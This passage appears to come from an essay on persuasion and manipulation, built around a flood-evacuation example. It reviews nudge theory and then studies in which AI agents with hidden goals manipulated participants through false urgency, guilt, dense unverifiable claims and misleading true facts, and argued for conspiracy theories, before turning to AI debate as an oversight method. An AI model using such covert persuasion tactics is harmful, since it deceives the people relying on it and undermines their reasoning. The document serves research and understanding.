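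In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague had students listen to a case for making final-year students pass an extra examination. Some heard that the rule might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years. The arguments were strong for some and weak for others, and came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school. Students whom the rule could affect responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the rest responded mainly to who had made them.

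The flood official is motivated but has little time to think. An earlier experiment comes closer to this situation. Petty and colleagues distracted students while they listened to a message. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive, because the students thought of fewer objections, and strong arguments less persuasive, because they missed how good the arguments were. The theory predicts that a tight deadline would have the same effect.

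Petty and Cacioppo also hold that attitudes formed by the peripheral route fade sooner and give way more easily to objections. An official who orders an evacuation because of a photograph may cancel it when the nursing home's manager complains.

### When a quick rule is the right one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that following a quick, simple rule is rational when its cue reliably points to the right answer, and that the rule can then do as well as methods that use far more information. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the American students correctly chose San Diego. All the German students did, though they knew less about both cities. Many of them had heard only of San Diego, and choosing the city you recognise works well because people hear more about large cities than small ones.

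San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego, so the same rule would now give those students the wrong answer. Advertisers can also buy recognition. Whether a rule is rational therefore depends on the circumstances in which it is used, including whether anyone is trying to exploit it.

A flood warden who has watched the river for thirty years may have hunches worth acting on, but a new official probably doesn't. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab found in 2003 that expert handball players chose worse options when they had longer to think.

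### Do cues give people reasons?

The philosopher Neil Levy goes further than Gigerenzer in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). The article is about *nudges*, changes in how someone presents a choice that leave every option open, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Critics say that nudges bypass reasoning and so threaten people's autonomy. Levy's argument against them has four premises:

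1. A reason is a consideration for or against an action or belief. Any mental process whose function is to respond to such considerations according to their force is a reasoning process, even if it is fast and unconscious.
2. Typical nudges supply reasons, often as implicit testimony. An employer who makes saving the default is in effect recommending it, and a recommendation is evidence.
3. The processes that respond to nudges have the function of responding to reasons. They can also give way to better information. For example, a candidate's place on the ballot mostly influences voters who know little about the candidates.
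4. Influence that presents reasons to a reasoning process does not bypass reasoning.

If so, nudges typically don't bypass reasoning. A harmful nudge threatens autonomy in the same way as a bad argument, by giving people bad reasons. In Levy's ballot example, voters may treat the top name as a recommendation, but in Australia officials draw the order by lot, so the top position isn't a recommendation.

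One objection to defaults and framing is that they seem to exploit a weakness, because people are more susceptible to them when tired, stressed or doing two things at once. Levy replies that people who can't assess a question for themselves should give more weight to what others think, and that someone under strain is temporarily less expert. He interprets a study of lung specialists this way. Of the doctors who were only given a description of a patient, 54% ordered a CT scan. Of those told that a colleague had already ordered the scan but nobody had performed it, 71% left the order in place. The researchers blamed an irrational bias, but Levy points out that a colleague's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one.

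Grundmann accepts in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* that some nudges work by giving people reasons, but denies that most do. People often accept a default because changing it takes effort. They avoid options described as losses, though a loss matters no more than a gain of the same size. Voters who know little about the candidates may choose the one they like most, which is easier than judging who would be best.

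In a later reply to Levy, Grundmann adds that shoppers would surely still slightly prefer products at eye level, even if they knew the shop had arranged its shelves at random. He also cites Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When the experimenter's confederates gave an obviously wrong answer, participants agreed with them 37% of the time. A picture of eyes behind a coffee machine makes more people pay for their coffee, though they know nobody is watching.

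As Grundmann reports, Levy answers that agreement among one's peers is an excellent reason to believe something, and that a feeling of liking or dislike is a kind of testimony from oneself. The first answer is right about many cases but fits Asch's experiment badly, because the participants could see the correct line. The experiment is also weak evidence about belief. Asch found much less conformity when participants wrote their answers privately, so many who conformed aloud probably didn't believe what they said. Testimony from oneself is hard to take literally, as Grundmann says. But he calls his own conclusion tentative and agrees with Levy that more experiments are needed to settle how nudges work.

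### Deceiving someone who reasons well

Even if Levy is right about bypassing, a nudge can be objectionable in other ways. His earlier article *Nudges in a post-truth world* defended "nudges to reason", which make people more receptive to evidence, for instance by having someone from their own political side present it. Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, objects that such nudges may still deceive. In his example, a person must choose between A and B, and only two facts are relevant. Either fact alone would favour A, but together they favour B. A speaker who mentions only one deceives the listener without interfering with their reasoning.

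Suppose a town has two roads out and water is about to cover both. Someone who hears about the danger on only one road should leave at once by the other, but someone who hears about both should go upstairs. A system could therefore get people onto the road by mentioning only one of the dangers.

Keeling also thinks it is disrespectful to make a newspaper print opposing views so that its readers become more receptive to them, because this assumes the readers can't choose their own sources. Levy, in *Nudges to reason*, replies that the readers can still skip the extra articles. He agrees that nudges can deceive, but says arguments can too, so this is no special objection to nudging. That seems right, but a speaker who wants to use cues honestly still needs a way to tell which ones are deceptive. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises a related worry.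 People can reason well when nudged, but designers can rely on that reasoning to guide them towards the designers' own ends.

### When a cue is fair

If a cue can work as implicit testimony, it can also mislead as testimony can. An official who sees a red banner across the warning will take it as a sign that tonight is unusually dangerous, even if no words say so. Levy's and Gigerenzer's ideas together suggest that a cue is fair when it tracks what the listener thinks it tracks, though neither writer states this condition.

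We can work out how much the banner misleads. Suppose floods follow 20% of the nights on which the system sends a message, and the official assumes the banner appears before 80% of floods and on 10% of the other nights. Out of a hundred such nights, the official would expect 16 banners before floods and 8 on other nights, so they take a banner to mean a 67% chance of flooding (16 ÷ 24). If the system actually shows the banner on 40% of the other nights, there are 32 false banners, and the true chance is only 33% (16 ÷ 48). The town can check for this by asking officials what they think the banner means and comparing their answers with the system's records.

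A true statement can fail the condition too. "Every other town on the river has evacuated" sounds like several independent judgements, but the towns may all have followed the same system, like the disciples of Goldman's guru. "Approved by the county engineer" suggests that the engineer has looked at tonight's forecast, but they may only have approved buying the system last spring. An analogy with 1998 is fair if tonight's conditions resemble those that caused that flood. If the town has raised the embankment since then, the system should report that.

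The 10% death rate that Dr Rasmussin quoted to Ms Jackson also fails it. On Levy's view, she may have been reasonable to take the gloomier figure as advice about what was good for her, but he did not choose it to give her that advice.

A method of persuasion can be reliable without being legitimate. In another case from Grundmann, a charismatic politician has committed murder, and his loyal followers ignore overwhelming evidence. Alicia, who handles public relations for the court, picks unflattering photographs of him, and the followers come to dislike him and believe he is guilty. Alicia knows he is guilty and wants people to believe the truth, so her method reliably produces true beliefs. Grundmann argues that, on certain theories of knowledge, the followers *know* he is guilty. He leaves open whether anyone should use such methods. The photographs fail the fairness condition because the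 followers take them as signs of what the man is like, when Alicia chose them because she knew the verdict.

The condition must also account for what the speaker knows about the particular case. Even if a siren signals real danger nine times out of ten, a system that knows a short circuit set it off tonight can't fairly cite it as a reason to leave.

Some influences don't meet the condition because the listener doesn't take them as evidence of anything. If "Evacuate" is already selected on the screen, one official may read this as a recommendation, while an exhausted one may just press the button. Only the first influence can meet the condition. The system could instead state its recommendation in words and leave both options unselected.

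### Fear

A photograph of River Street in 1998 could help an official who has never seen a flood understand what 1.8 metres of water does to a street. If tonight's forecast is for a similar depth, the fear the photograph causes is appropriate to the danger. If the forecast is for 20 centimetres, the photograph is misleading, even if the system states the correct depth below it.

Fear tends to depend much more on how bad an outcome would be than on how likely it is. The same photograph would be about as frightening at a 4% chance of flooding as at 40%, so the system needs to put the probability next to it. Moving frail people at night can kill some of them, but that danger is hard to photograph. If the system illustrates the flood and mentions the risks of moving people in a line of text, it makes the flood more vivid than the move. It could use pictures of neither danger, or describe what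 each would mean for one particular resident.

### Real and invented deadlines

In the flood case, the deadline is real. Suppose it is nine o'clock, water will cover the road at about 9:40, and loading the buses and driving out takes 35 minutes. The official has to give the order by 9:05. That deadline is a reason to decide quickly, and a material fact that the system would be wrong to leave out. The official can also check part of it easily, because they may know how long the buses take.

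An invented deadline can change which decision seems best, even if everything else in the message is true. Suppose that the road will really stay open until eleven, and a gauge reading at ten will show for certain whether the river will come over the embankment. Count the harm of an evacuation as 1 and the harm of a flood with everyone still in place as 4. At a 40% chance of flooding, the expected harms are:

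| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 1 |
| Keep everyone in place all night | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Wait for the reading, then evacuate only if a flood is coming | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

An official who believes the system's invented deadline of 9:05 will compare only the first two options and evacuate. Waiting would be much better, assuming that leaving later is no more dangerous.

An invented deadline is worse than most other false statements of the same size because the urgency it creates makes it harder to check. An official who hears a false gauge reading can still telephone the engineer, but one who hears a false deadline may not make the call. The false deadline also pushes the official towards the peripheral route, relying on cues instead of weighing reasons, which makes them less likely to notice that anything is wrong.

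A system can create a deadline without lying about it. If it finishes the forecast at eight and holds it until nine, the official has only five minutes to act, but only because the system waited. The town could detect this by recording when each forecast was ready and when the system sent it. Safety margins are a milder problem. A system that includes a ten-minute margin could say "order by 8:55, or 9:05 at the latest" instead of presenting 8:55 as the limit. The official can then decide whether to use the margin for another telephone call.

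### Experiments with AI systems

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether established psychological tactics make an AI system with a hidden aim more effective. They asked 233 people to imagine making financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

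All three agents ran on GPT-4o. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people towards one of the harmful options. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics, including guilt, charm and urgency.

| Result | Helpful agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (financial) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
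| Switched to the good option (financial) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the good option (emotional) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the results section. The abstract gives higher financial figures for the first two agents (35.8% and 62.3%), but those do not fit the effect sizes the researchers report.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, but it may have made the agent's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants who met the agent with the list mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who met the agent with only the hidden goal. Most people still found both agents helpful. The agent with the list used urgency in only 3% of its financial replies and 0.3% of its emotional ones, so the experiment shows very little about false deadlines. The choices were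 also hypothetical, and nobody had to hurry.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on Gemini 3 Pro, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine studies about public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided information, and the others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues in one version, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other. They tracked eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

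The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. There, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. These percentages are rough because another language model counted the cues, and it agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with other human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

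On policy, the model instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, but it was not significantly more persuasive than the other version. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did. In the other two areas, the instructions to manipulate did help on some measures. They led more people to strengthen a view they already leaned towards on investments, and more people to switch sides on health supplements.

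People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, neither this study nor the one by Sabour and colleagues offers much evidence that a system must frighten people to persuade them.

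Both experiments gave the manipulative systems a goal that participants didn't know about. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people find out about the goal during the conversation. They adapted an agent and a list of 17 tactics from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), and 488 people in the US asked the agent for advice on a topic they chose. The agent secretly pushed them towards a harmful conclusion, such as that they should take large risks with their money.

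After the agent's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small label marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the tactic highlighted, with an explanation of how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same agent without the notice, labels or explanations.

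Participants without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's conclusion on a scale from 0 to 100, while those with the labels moved 3.3 points. This is direct evidence that most of the agent's influence failed the disclosure test, since it largely disappeared once people knew about it. However, participants with the labels rarely confronted the agent. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance. Both groups' confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points.

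The labels came with the warning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming a tactic from the effect of being told that the chatbot might be manipulative. It also used no honest agent. If the warning made people equally suspicious of good advice, it could lead an official to ignore an accurate flood alert.

The labels depended on information that a user would not normally have, because the agent planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface read the plan. Smith and colleagues had also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. An official who has only the warning would probably also struggle to identify its tactics. They would find it easier to check a particular claim, such as when the water will reach the road.

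## Many claims in little time

The flood system could also fill its five minutes with facts. In experiments from 2026, AI systems averaged about 37 fact-checkable claims per persuasive conversation. The number of such claims in a conversation is its *claim density*. With 37 claims in five minutes, the official would have about eight seconds for each, enough to read it but not to call anyone about it. That many claims can look like strong support even though nobody could check them all in the time available.

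### Facts against other strategies

The largest test of what makes language models persuasive ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

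Each model received one of eight instructions. The simplest, which just told it to be as persuasive as possible, moved people 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Two techniques that had worked for human campaigners did worse than the simplest instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

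Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports research that found no benefit from tailored messages or from conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

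Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the models fully trained by their developers. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so these figures are weaker evidence of causation than the comparison between instructions.

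Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also built a system that generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an effect of 15.9 points. Its conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

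The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A town that trained its flood system on how often officials obeyed it could therefore unintentionally make the system less accurate.

### AI against skilled people

If claim density matters this much, a machine that writes hundreds of words in a second has an advantage over a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three used ten UK policy questions, and the models had instructions to persuade with information. Nobody told the listeners whether they were writing to a person or an AI.

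| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been due to chance. No individual's estimated effect exceeded 9.9 points, while the AI's averaged 13.9. Among listeners who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24%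 to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI, instructed to explain what donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

These were text conversations between strangers, and the people could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. A flood warden might do much better on the telephone with the official, who has known the warden for twenty years.

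Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Fading matters less when a decision can't be undone, as when an official has second thoughts in the spring but has already moved the nursing home's residents.

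### The same AI at human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to about 55 words per message, with a delay of about 92 seconds. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated zero, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

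Listeners' ratings were consistent with the loss of information. On 100-point scales, they rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well people felt understood fell by only half as much.

The restricted AI still moved people 9.7 points, about as far as the coached debaters did. It kept roughly 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect with a third of the claims. A town that limited its flood system to short messages would weaken the system's influence but not remove it.

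The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show that the claims alone made the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The debaters' figures fit that finding less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies they made about three before coaching and four or five after. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Either its extra claims were less persuasive, or the debaters had some other advantage that made up for having fewer.

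### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

A long list of claims would be less dangerous to listeners who could spot the false ones, but listeners in the 2026 experiments mostly could not. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

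Early research on AI and false beliefs was encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20%. This could mean that the truth has an advantage when someone presents enough evidence, or that GPT-4 Turbo would have been just as convincing arguing for the conspiracy theories.

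Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both directions. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and belief changed as follows on a scale from 0 to 100:

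| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the truth had no advantage on average, although arguments against a theory more often changed people's minds by a very large amount. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

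Requiring the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and barely affected arguments against one. The requirement worked partly by making it harder for the model to argue for the theory. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not really do so. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, even though few of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, or misleading people with true but suggestive facts taken out of context.

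After the model had argued for a theory, a second conversation that corrected its false claims reversed the damage, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But this requires time for another conversation and someone who knows which claims were false. An official with five minutes before the buses must leave will get the correction too late.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. All four models have since been replaced, but the difference shows that developers can train a capable model to resist such instructions, and that some had not done so.

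### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little evidence. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point a particular listener responds to. Or people may take the number of claims itself as a sign that the case is strong. Whether the method respects the listener's rational agency depends largely on which explanation is right.

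If each claim adds evidence, people who hear more claims should change their minds more, and the speaker has simply informed them. Facts persuaded people more than stories and moral appeals did, which supports this view. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones did. People who can't tell which claims are false may still be reasoning sensibly from what they hear, in which case the problem is the false claims the speaker gives them.

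True claims can also mislead if they all favour one side. Suppose the flood system has forty considerations. Each has a 60% chance of favouring evacuation if a flood is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't, independently of the others. Tonight twenty favour evacuating and twenty favour waiting, so they cancel out and the chance of flooding stays at its initial 40%. But suppose the system mentions only the twenty that favour evacuating, and the official takes each one at face value. Each claim then multiplies the odds of a flood by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). The official's estimate rises to about 84% after five claims and over 99.9% after all twenty.

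So a one-sided speaker who has more time and gives more true facts can leave a trusting listener further from the truth. A quick remedy is for the official to ask how many considerations the system has and how many point the other way. If the system answers that it has forty and that twenty point the other way, that undoes the whole effect.

The second explanation treats a long list as a search for a claim that moves the listener. If each claim has a one-in-ten chance of moving a given listener, 12 claims will include at least one that works for 72% of listeners, and 37 claims will for 98%. The ratio between those percentages is close to the ratio between the restricted and unrestricted AI's effects. This is weak support because the one-in-ten figure is an assumption chosen to fit, and any explanation in which later claims matter less would produce a similar pattern.

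The small benefit of personalisation counts against the search explanation. If people respond to very different points, a model that has read someone's own reasons for their opinion should be able to choose the right point immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded in 2025 that people differ fairly little in what persuades them. The models may also have made poor use of the information they had.

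Whether finding a receptive point respects someone's agency depends on what makes them receptive. An official may be most worried about the nursing home's oxygen supply, and the twenty-third claim on the list may be that the home's generator is in the basement. That is a good reason, and the official would recognise it as one. But the twenty-third claim could just as easily play on a grudge against the engineer who advises waiting. A system that keeps listing claims until one works doesn't distinguish between these cases, and Klenk considers such indifference typical of manipulation. The system could instead ask what the official is most worried about and answer that, which would also take less time.

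On the third explanation, listeners treat the number of claims as a cue. This can be reasonable when the speaker is a person, because someone who can recite thirty relevant facts has probably studied the subject. The cue means much less when the speaker is a language model, which can list facts with almost no effort. In conversations that averaged 35 claims, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one, so its ability to produce a long list is weak evidence of which side is right.

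Several findings fit this explanation, including that false claims can persuade and that longer explanations raise people's trust in a model's answers without helping them judge those answers. The follow-up survey fits it less well. Opinions based on cues should fade faster than opinions based on arguments, but the AI kept 14% of its effect while the human persuaders kept 5% of theirs. Both percentages are small, so this is not strong evidence either way.

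People are probably persuaded in part by the number of claims itself, which they take as a cue that a position is well supported, but nobody has isolated this effect. Researchers could test it directly by giving everyone the same 12 relevant facts and giving half of them another 25 that are true but irrelevant. If the longer version persuaded more people, it would be hard to explain the result by added evidence or by people hearing an extra point they were receptive to.

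### Arguing back

People who have to take in a stream of claims have little time to think of objections, and they may also be less inclined to raise objections with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view.

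Participants who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks they argued less because people see little point in arguing with something whose opinion they can't change. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

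The difference shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading it. It also shrank when participants received a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so the difference is hard to compare with the effect of claim density. The difference probably explains little of the AI's lead over the debaters, because those listeners did not know which kind of partner they had.

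Arguing less can be reasonable, since someone who thinks up reasons for an opinion mainly because it was challenged may just become more stubborn. In the flood case, though, the official may know things the system doesn't, such as what the warden saw at noon. If new information really can change the forecast, the system should say so and ask for it. Based on Tomaino's findings, that would make the official more willing to object, and the objection might improve the forecast.

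### Persuasion in everyday use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For one group, they instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used it without those instructions, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

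Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a five-point scale, the changes were 0.05 and 0.49 points.

The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. When the subject did come up, the chatbot usually gave it only a sentence or two. The sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. That fits the evidence on claim density, since a passing remark has room for very few claims.

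The rarity of stealth arguments does not fully explain their smaller effect, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received one. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but changed their minds no more. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of many stealth arguments had had weeks to fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect of being in the stealth group was 0.099. This comparison was not randomised, and the figure is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

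Although this campaign was restrained, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but more of them would notice. Outsiders could also detect such a campaign by sending the chatbot the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers.

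The experiment covered one policy that few people feel strongly about, and it changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. It is good evidence that a chatbot has trouble slipping politics into answers about recipes and travel plans. It is much less reassuring about the flood system, which doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject or hide that it is trying to persuade. The official has asked about the flood and will read whatever the system sends, so their exchange is much more like the single open conversation.

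## Letting an opponent choose what the judge checks

An official who can't check 37 claims in five minutes could still check one. If the flood system chose which one, it could choose a claim sure to hold up, and an official who chose at random would probably miss the false one. *Debate* leaves the choice to a second AI system, which wins by exposing a mistake.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge who knows less than they do decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. The game favours honesty only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues think researchers have to test whether this holds in each setting.

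Debate was designed mainly for training. Developers would reward systems for winning debates, hoping this would teach the systems to answer honestly, and a trained system could then answer without a debate. The flood official would again be relying on the system's word, though perhaps with better reason. Alternatively, the official could judge a debate on the night, with one short check replacing the full justification.

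### One path through the argument

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The debater for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists every beach, fare and temperature. Instead, each statement responds to the one before it. A debater that switches to Hawaii loses, because it has given up its first answer.

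The possible objections and replies form a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If every statement had ten possible replies, a debate with six replies could take a million paths, and the judge would see only one of them. That path is evidence about the whole tree because each debater picks the branch that suits it best. If there were a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, a good opponent would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell which moves in a professional game were good, but can count the score at the end and infer who is probably the better player.

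A short exchange can settle a dispute over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a simulation moves the river forward in a million small steps. The system that defends it, the *prover*, gives the river's state at the halfway point and at the end. Its opponent, the *critic*, picks the half where it claims there is a mistake, the prover gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about twenty halvings, one step is left, and the judge checks only that step.

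This fails if the steps involve chance, as rainfall does. A dishonest prover could choose the supposedly random rainfall so that each hour looked plausible but the whole night was extremely improbable. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed different rules that can handle chance.

### How far a judge's reach extends

To see how much debate could add in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. "Fast" means that the running time grows *polynomially*, no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can settle only questions that a fast algorithm can answer. If a debater can give it a solution, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a large sudoku. If an opponent can object,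 it can also settle questions such as whether some move is good against every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another level of move and reply to the questions it can settle.

If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. One such question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. A computer needs little memory for this because it only has to keep a running total, but testing every number would take far too long. In a debate, the prover states the total and how much of it comes from each half of the range. The critic names the half with the wrong count, and they repeat the process on that half until there is only one number left for the judge to test.

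The theorem shows that an honest debater can win if it plays perfectly, but not that training will produce such a debater. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy, not a prediction about real systems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on overseeing powerful AI should centre on learning.

### Cross-examination

A polynomial amount of reading can still take far longer than five minutes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They count the bits (yes-or-no values) the judge has to look at, and call the smallest sufficient number the question's *debate query complexity*. Their main tool is *cross-examination*, in which one side writes out its reasoning and the other picks one step for the judge to check.

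A toy version of the flood decision has four steps. In it, the river is above three metres, the embankment is leaking, it is raining hard, the pumps are running, and people are still at home. The prover argues, wrongly, that the town need not evacuate.

| Step | Rule | Correct value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | River above three metres *and* embankment leaking | Yes | No |
| 2 | Raining hard *and* pumps off | No | No |
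| 3 | Step 1 *or* step 2 (the district will flood) | Yes | No |
| 4 | Step 3 *and* people at home (evacuate) | Yes | No |

The debate then goes as follows:

1. The prover writes down a value for every step.
2. The critic either accepts them all or names a step whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. Here it names step 1.
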